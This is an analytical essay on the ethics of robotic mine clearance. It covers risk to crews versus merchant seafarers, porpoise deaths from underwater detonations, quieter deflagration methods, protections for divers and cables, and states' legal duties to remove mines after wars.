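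Participants who distrusted allies would gain more from control over the software than from a higher share of local parts. If the Australian navy holds the encryption keys and the source code, it can cancel a captured vessel's access, fix a security flaw, and retrain the recognition software on data from Australian seabeds without anyone's permission. It would also need its own technicians and a contractual right to make repairs. This would create fewer jobs than a factory, so participants who wanted Australian parts for security may have been asking for something different from those who wanted them for employment.

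## What ethical concerns does robotic mine clearance raise?

The strongest moral argument for clearing mines with robots is that losing an uncrewed vessel doesn't kill a crew, though the navy can still lose money, secrets and evidence.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued for uncrewed aircraft in 2010 using what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to do a worthwhile job must not expose that person to a lethal risk unless the risk helps to get the job done in a way that safer means can't. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing drones as one more step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe for the warrior's better protection".

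The argument is more convincing for minehunters than for armed drones. Critics of drones object that the operator kills people who cannot strike back, but minehunters target mines, which have no people inside.

The duty to use a robot instead of risking a person also applies to divers, whom a navy can easily forget when it talks about replacing ships. Stephen N R reports that at Hormuz the US Navy had both divers and robotic craft that could destroy mines. If a robot was available for a particular mine and would have worked as well, the Navy should have used it. The Navy may have had too few robots, or found them too slow in a strait under attack, but a commander should have to give any such reason.

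### When the risk passes to merchant sailors

Strawser's principle allows a navy to send a crew when a robot would do the job worse. Using a robot that misses more mines reduces the risk to the navy's own people but increases it for the crews of tankers that pass through later.

Suppose a lane holds ten mines, and a crewed minehunter would find 95 percent of them while a robotic system would find 85 percent. The crewed ship would leave 0.5 mines on average, and the robots would leave 1.5. In a busy lane, a merchant ship would eventually hit almost any mine that remained. If the crewed ship had a 2 percent chance of striking a mine while it worked, using robots instead would spare the navy 0.02 strikes on average but cause about one extra strike on merchant ships.

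In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some autonomous weapons, provided they redistribute risk fairly. By that standard, the exchange above seems unfair. Navy sailors accept danger as part of the job and have training and protective equipment for it. Merchant seafarers have neither, and they had no say in how thoroughly the navy searched.

If one pass by the robots leaves more mines than a crewed ship would, the navy can often send the robots again instead of a crew. A second pass would leave about 0.2 mines, fewer than the crewed ship, provided that the two passes don't miss the same mines. Since the robots have no crew aboard to endanger, the navy has little excuse for stopping early. A navy that uses robots to spare crews therefore also has a duty to use some of the added safety to search longer.

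Searching longer also harms any seafarers stuck behind the mines. The DeepDraft's *Hormuz Mine-Clearance Claim Meets Seven-Vessel Traffic* (2026) reported on 29 August, two days after the American announcement, that 400 ships and 6,000 seafarers were still trapped, citing the International Maritime Organization. Ten more days of searching would have added 60,000 person-days to their wait if mines had been the only thing keeping them there.

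Iran was still attacking ships, so mines were not the only danger. Schuler (2026), in *INTERTANKO*, quotes the marine director of INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, as saying that members would make their own decisions and put the safety of their crews above all. But owners make those decisions for the crews who sail. Some union agreements let seafarers refuse to enter a designated war zone, but that right doesn't help much once the ship is inside.

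A robot should also be compared with whatever else is available to clear the mines, which may not include a good crewed minehunter. The US Navy had no crewed minehunters left in the Gulf when the war with Iran began. If the alternative is no clearance at all, merchant sailors also benefit from an imperfect robot.

The balance between crews and seafarers also depends on the software's settings. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that a system designed mainly to protect soldiers behaves differently from one designed around legal concerns, which might miss more real targets to avoid attacking wrong ones. That trade-off makes sense for a weapon aimed at people, but in a minehunter it would leave more mines that merchant ships could hit. A designer therefore shouldn't copy it from other autonomous weapons without considering this effect.

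### The porpoises of the Fehmarn Belt

Over four days in August 2019, the German navy blew up 42 British mines from the Second World War in the Fehmarn Belt, a nature conservation area in the Baltic Sea. The mines lay along a busy shipping route, and the navy feared that they might go off by themselves. According to *A report by the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation*, a statement from the German environment ministry (BMUV), the navy first took its usual measures to scare animals away. Measurements showed that the explosions were still loud enough to injure or kill harbour porpoises in nearly the whole protected area, and that porpoises were there at the time.

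Between late August and the end of November, 41 dead porpoises turned up on the nearby coast, slightly more than in previous years. Scientists examined 24 of them. Eight had most likely died of injuries typical of a blast, such as dislocated middle-ear bones and bleeding in the fatty tissue that carries sound to the ears. Two more had signs of blast injury as well as another cause of death. One of the two had died in a fishing net, and *Current species protection does not serve its porpoise*, a review of threats to Baltic porpoises, attributes that death to hearing loss from a blast.

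The ministry did not blame the navy for any particular death, because the animals died over several months and another explosion could have caused the same injuries. Later work supports this caution. *Advances in the inner ear analysis of cetaceans* (Morell, 2026) reports scans of 181 ears in a German project on porpoises from the North and Baltic Seas. Twenty-eight had broken or dislocated bones, two of them because of ship strikes. Such damage is apparently not rare, although some of the 2019 animals may be in that sample and a broken ear bone doesn't prove there was a blast.

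Even so, the sound levels, the timing and the injuries together make the mines the most likely cause of most of the eight deaths.

Counting dead porpoises probably understates the harm from underwater explosions. Porpoises find food by echolocation, so one that has lost some of its hearing may starve or drown months later, far from the blast. *Raise the Shields* (Dylewska, von Pein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, which estimated that 88 explosions in one year could have permanently damaged the hearing of between 1,280 and 5,450 porpoises, or roughly 15 to 62 per explosion. The porpoises of the Baltic Proper, east of the Fehmarn Belt, are critically endangered, so a few such explosions there could affect the whole population.

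### Burning the explosive instead of detonating it

Navies normally destroy a mine by setting off a charge beside it. A quieter method, deflagration, burns the explosive away. A small shaped charge, typically 250 grams, turns a metal cone into a jet at about 5,000 °C. The jet punches a hole one or two centimetres wide in the casing and ignites the explosive inside, which burns for a few seconds until the casing splits.

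In January 2022 the Danish navy compared detonating mines with burning their explosive (deflagration), using six wartime British mines lying less than 20 metres deep. Lepper, Cheong and colleagues recorded the sound up to about 25 kilometres away (*In-situ comparison of high-order detonations and low-order deflagration methodologies*, 2024). Burning was 15 to 20 decibels quieter, which means that the peak pressure was between a sixth and a tenth as high, and it left no crater.

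Burning the mines didn't leave a clean seabed either. Pieces of casing and unburnt explosive lay within a few metres of each mine, the researchers found some evidence of explosive chemicals in the sediment, and the Danes later detonated the remains of two of the four mines they had burned. Detonation also causes chemical pollution. Maser and Strehse (2020), in *Don't Blast*, warn that blowing up old munitions where they lie increases the hazard to people who eat seafood. Lepper and colleagues' recordings suggest one reason. Most of the detonations were about as loud as the fresh charge alone should have been, so much of the old explosive probably never went off and may have scattered instead. After burning, a robot could at least go back and collect the pieces.

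The wind-farm developer Ocean Winds (2024) reports similar results from a larger clearance. It measured 31 disposals by burning and concluded that porpoises were at risk of hearing injury within 1.5 kilometres, compared with 2.55 to 14.25 kilometres if the same munitions had detonated. The detonation range is a prediction, and it overstates the benefit of burning if it assumes that old explosive detonates completely. The Danish comparison is more trustworthy because it uses measurements of both methods.

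In January 2025 the UK government's *Marine environment* (2025) made quiet methods the default for commercial projects. Developers may detonate a munition only in extraordinary circumstances or after a quiet method has failed at least three times. The armed forces are exempt. The Ministry of Defence explains that it clears explosives in the UK when civil authorities need urgent help, using small teams with limited equipment. That is a fair reason to exempt emergency work, but a much weaker one for exempting a planned operation like the one in the Fehmarn Belt.

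Burning may suit robots even in wartime. Lepper and colleagues point out that bomb disposal units used the method before industry did. A vehicle could carry forty 250-gram charges for the weight of one 10-kilogram charge, so it could deal with more mines on one trip. A modern mine would also be much louder if it detonated than a wartime relic whose explosive has decayed, so burning it would spare animals more. But the jet has to hit the explosive and not the electronics, which requires identifying the mine well and precise positioning. Someone must also check afterwards that the mine can no longer explode, so a commander in a hurry may reasonably prefer a method that doesn't need this check.

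### Deterrents, bubble curtains and watching for animals

An acoustic deterrent makes an unpleasant noise before the explosion so that animals swim away. JNCC (2025), which advises the British government on nature conservation, assumes that they swim at 1.5 metres per second. It also notes that detonating a 700-kilogram munition could permanently damage hearing up to 15 kilometres away. At the assumed speed, a porpoise beside the mine would need almost three hours to get out of range, and no deterrent reliably drives animals that far.

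The table shows how far Dylewska and colleagues' model predicts harm to porpoises from explosions in Gdańsk Bay, in Poland.

| Charge | Hearing injury within | Temporary hearing loss within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 17 km | 73 km |
| 250 g | 1.6 km | 12 km |
| 10 kg inside a bubble curtain | 0.05 km | 0.05 km |

With the 250-gram charge used for burning, a porpoise could swim out of the injury zone in 18 minutes. Deterrents therefore work best when combined with quiet disposal. They did too little in the Fehmarn Belt because the explosions were so large.

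Deterrents themselves also disturb animals. At a British wind farm, ScottishPower Renewables' *Impact of high-order UXO detonation on harbour porpoise presence* (2024) found effects on porpoises up to 15 or 20 kilometres away, but couldn't separate the effects of the explosions from those of the ships, the deterrents and the small charges meant to scare off fish. Germany prohibits scare charges, and JNCC advises against them. In wartime, a deterrent also reveals the operation to anyone listening.

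A bubble curtain is a ring of bubbles that rises from a pipe on the seabed and absorbs and reflects much of the sound of an explosion. The model's distance of 50 metres for both temporary hearing loss and injury is probably too short. Temporary hearing loss begins at a much lower sound level than injury, so it should extend farther, and the equal distances suggest that 50 metres is the shortest the model could resolve. Real curtains are also hard to use in deep water, but they clearly help, and they would have been practical for mines that had lain in the Baltic for more than 70 years. They are a poor choice in a live minefield, because a ship with compressors would have to lay pipe across a seabed that may hold other mines.

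JNCC also requires a check for animals before any disposal. Two trained observers watch the sea within a radius of at least a kilometre for at least an hour, in daylight and fairly calm weather. If they see a marine mammal, they delay the disposal until at least 20 minutes after the last sighting. The Americans at Hormuz couldn't have followed this procedure because they worked mostly at night to stay hidden. An underwater microphone on a vehicle could instead detect porpoise clicks and dolphin whistles, but it would miss a silent animal.

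Checking for nearby animals is useful only if someone can still stop the explosion. On 4 March 2011, three dolphins were found dead after US Navy divers practised destroying mines near San Diego. The divers had used a timer that nobody could stop once it was running (Federal Register, 2012). At the swimming speed JNCC assumes, an animal 900 metres away when a ten-minute timer starts can reach the charge by the time it explodes.

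The Navy preferred timers because they gave divers time to swim clear, and because radio equipment and extra wiring could set off a sensitive mine. With a robot, no diver needs that time. If the robot fires the charge through a cable, an operator can watch for animals and cancel the explosion up to the last second. An operator can't do this with an untethered vehicle that has lost its link, so the vehicle is no better than a timer unless it can detect an animal by sound and cancel the explosion itself.

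How long mine clearance should be delayed to protect porpoises depends on how the delay would affect people. Mines that have been in the sea since 1945 can usually be left there until the calves have grown, and a German government working group has considered banning detonations during the breeding season. When thousands of seafarers are trapped in a war zone, few people would delay clearance for months to protect porpoises. Using a quieter charge or an underwater microphone would hardly delay clearance, so war does not justify omitting them.

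### Divers, fishers, cables and wrecks

Divers can be hard to detect. Ordinary scuba gear releases noisy bubbles, but many military divers use rebreathers, which are much quieter. A navy can give its own divers acoustic tags that signal nearby vehicles not to fire. A fisherman diving for shellfish has no tag, so the best way to protect him is to use a surface boat to look for his boat.

| At risk | How the vessel could notice | Who should decide about a nearby detonation |
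|---|---|---|
| Navy divers | It listens for the divers' tags | The officer in charge of the dive |
| Fishers and other civilians | A surface boat watches with cameras and radar | The commander on the scene |
| Cables | It compares sonar and magnetic readings with charts | The commander, after warning the owner |
| Wrecks | It compares sonar images with earlier surveys | The heritage authority in peacetime, the commander in war |

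All of these methods miss things. Small fishing boats often carry no transponder, charts can put a cable in the wrong place, and a wreck may have broken up since the last survey. A vessel therefore shouldn't treat an empty sensor reading as permission to fire. It should be allowed to refuse to fire without human approval when it detects a person or a cable, because a mistaken refusal only causes some delay.

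When a mine lies against a cable, crews can usually do more than detonate it or leave it. A vehicle can burn out the explosive, which left no crater in the Danish trial. If the mine is stable enough, a crew can drag it away before destroying it. The German ministry says experts assess old munitions in a similar way, asking whether they can move a mine to shallow water or land before anyone considers blowing it up.

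The people at risk should have some influence before the operation starts. A cable company knows its route better than the navy does, and fishers know where they set their nets and what they have snagged on. They shouldn't have a veto, because a single cable owner could then keep a strait closed. But a navy loses nothing by consulting them unless the operation must stay secret. In the Fehmarn Belt, the navy consulted the shipping authority beforehand, but the conservation agency began investigating after the explosions had become public. Consulting the agency earlier might have led to a different date or a quieter method.

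### Is mine clearance purely defensive?

The Australian researchers chose the mine vessel as their example of a defensive system and the bomb-dropping drone as their example of an offensive one. Calling mine clearance defensive is fair in many cases. Clearing a mine from an international strait, for example, removes a danger to every passing ship, whatever its flag, and threatens nobody.

A country may lay mines to keep out an invader, in which case the side clearing them is the attacker. In October 1950, about 3,000 mines off Wonsan, in North Korea, delayed an American landing while minesweepers cleared a path to the beach. Two of the minesweepers sank. Robots would have saved those crews, but they would also have allowed an earlier landing, which is good or bad depending on whether one thinks the landing was justified.

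Even at Hormuz, clearing mines protected neutral crews but also helped one side move its friends' oil while the same forces stopped its enemy's. The American commander said that his forces had helped 1,500 ships through the strait. Schuler reports that he also said Iran had exported no oil since the United States reimposed its blockade. On 5 September, after Iran had fired missiles at American warships, US forces struck three Iranian tankers.

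Mine clearance vehicles are also easy to put to other uses. A vehicle that can carry an explosive charge to a mine can also lay mines in a harbour, and the US Navy developed its large uncrewed submarine, Orca, with minelaying as its first mission. A minehunting survey maps the seabed in detail, including cables and places where a submarine could hide, so coastal states have reason to object when a foreign navy offers to look for mines in their waters.

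Clearing mines from another state's waters without its permission can violate that state's sovereignty, a concern that predates robotic mine clearance. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths, because it must have known of the mines and had given no warning. The court also ruled that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the British had found mines in a channel that ships had a right to use.

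Whether mine clearance is defensive or offensive depends on the operation it supports, so a designer can't ensure that a minehunter is used only for defence. A designer can limit misuse a little by leaving out the fittings for carrying mines. A navy can do more by getting the coastal state's consent and sharing the mine survey with that state. It should also stop using "it only clears mines" as a reason for lighter oversight. Participants in the Australian survey gave the submarine a lot of freedom after reading about a defensive task, but nobody has asked whether they would have given it as much freedom to clear a beach for an assault.

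### Removing mines after a war

When a war ends, the 1907 Hague convention on contact mines also requires each state to do its utmost to remove the mines it laid. Each state must clear its own waters as quickly as possible, and if it laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are.

The convention has large gaps. It covers only contact mines, because influence mines came later, and it formally applies only if every state in the war has joined it. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval war, applies the duty to mines generally, but it isn't a treaty.

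States have also done a poor job of meeting their duty to clear mines. Combatants laid about 175,000 mines in the Baltic during the two world wars, according to *Current species protection does not serve its porpoise*, and many are probably still there. Clearing them has been dangerous and expensive, and the danger gave governments a defensible reason to leave many of them alone. Robots weaken that excuse. A state's "utmost" presumably depends on what it can do, so a government with a fleet of uncrewed minehunters can't cite the risk to its sailors as easily as one that would have to send a crewed ship.

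Easier clearance could also tempt states to lay more mines, since they could expect to remove them later. However, states laid mines in enormous numbers when clearing them was slow and deadly, so the difficulty of removal doesn't seem to have deterred them much.

The design of the mines, the politics of clearing them and the records of their positions matter more than the price of the robots. After the 1973 peace agreement on Vietnam, the US Navy swept the approaches to Haiphong, which it had mined the year before, and only one mine exploded. Most had already destroyed themselves or stopped working, as their designers intended. Iran's promise to clear its mines from Hormuz failed for political reasons, which better robots wouldn't have changed. And if Iran lost track of some of those mines, as American officials believe, it couldn't have fully met the duty to report their positions.

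A state that can't reach its own mines because its enemy controls the water can still hand over its records of them and pay for someone else's robots to clear the mines.
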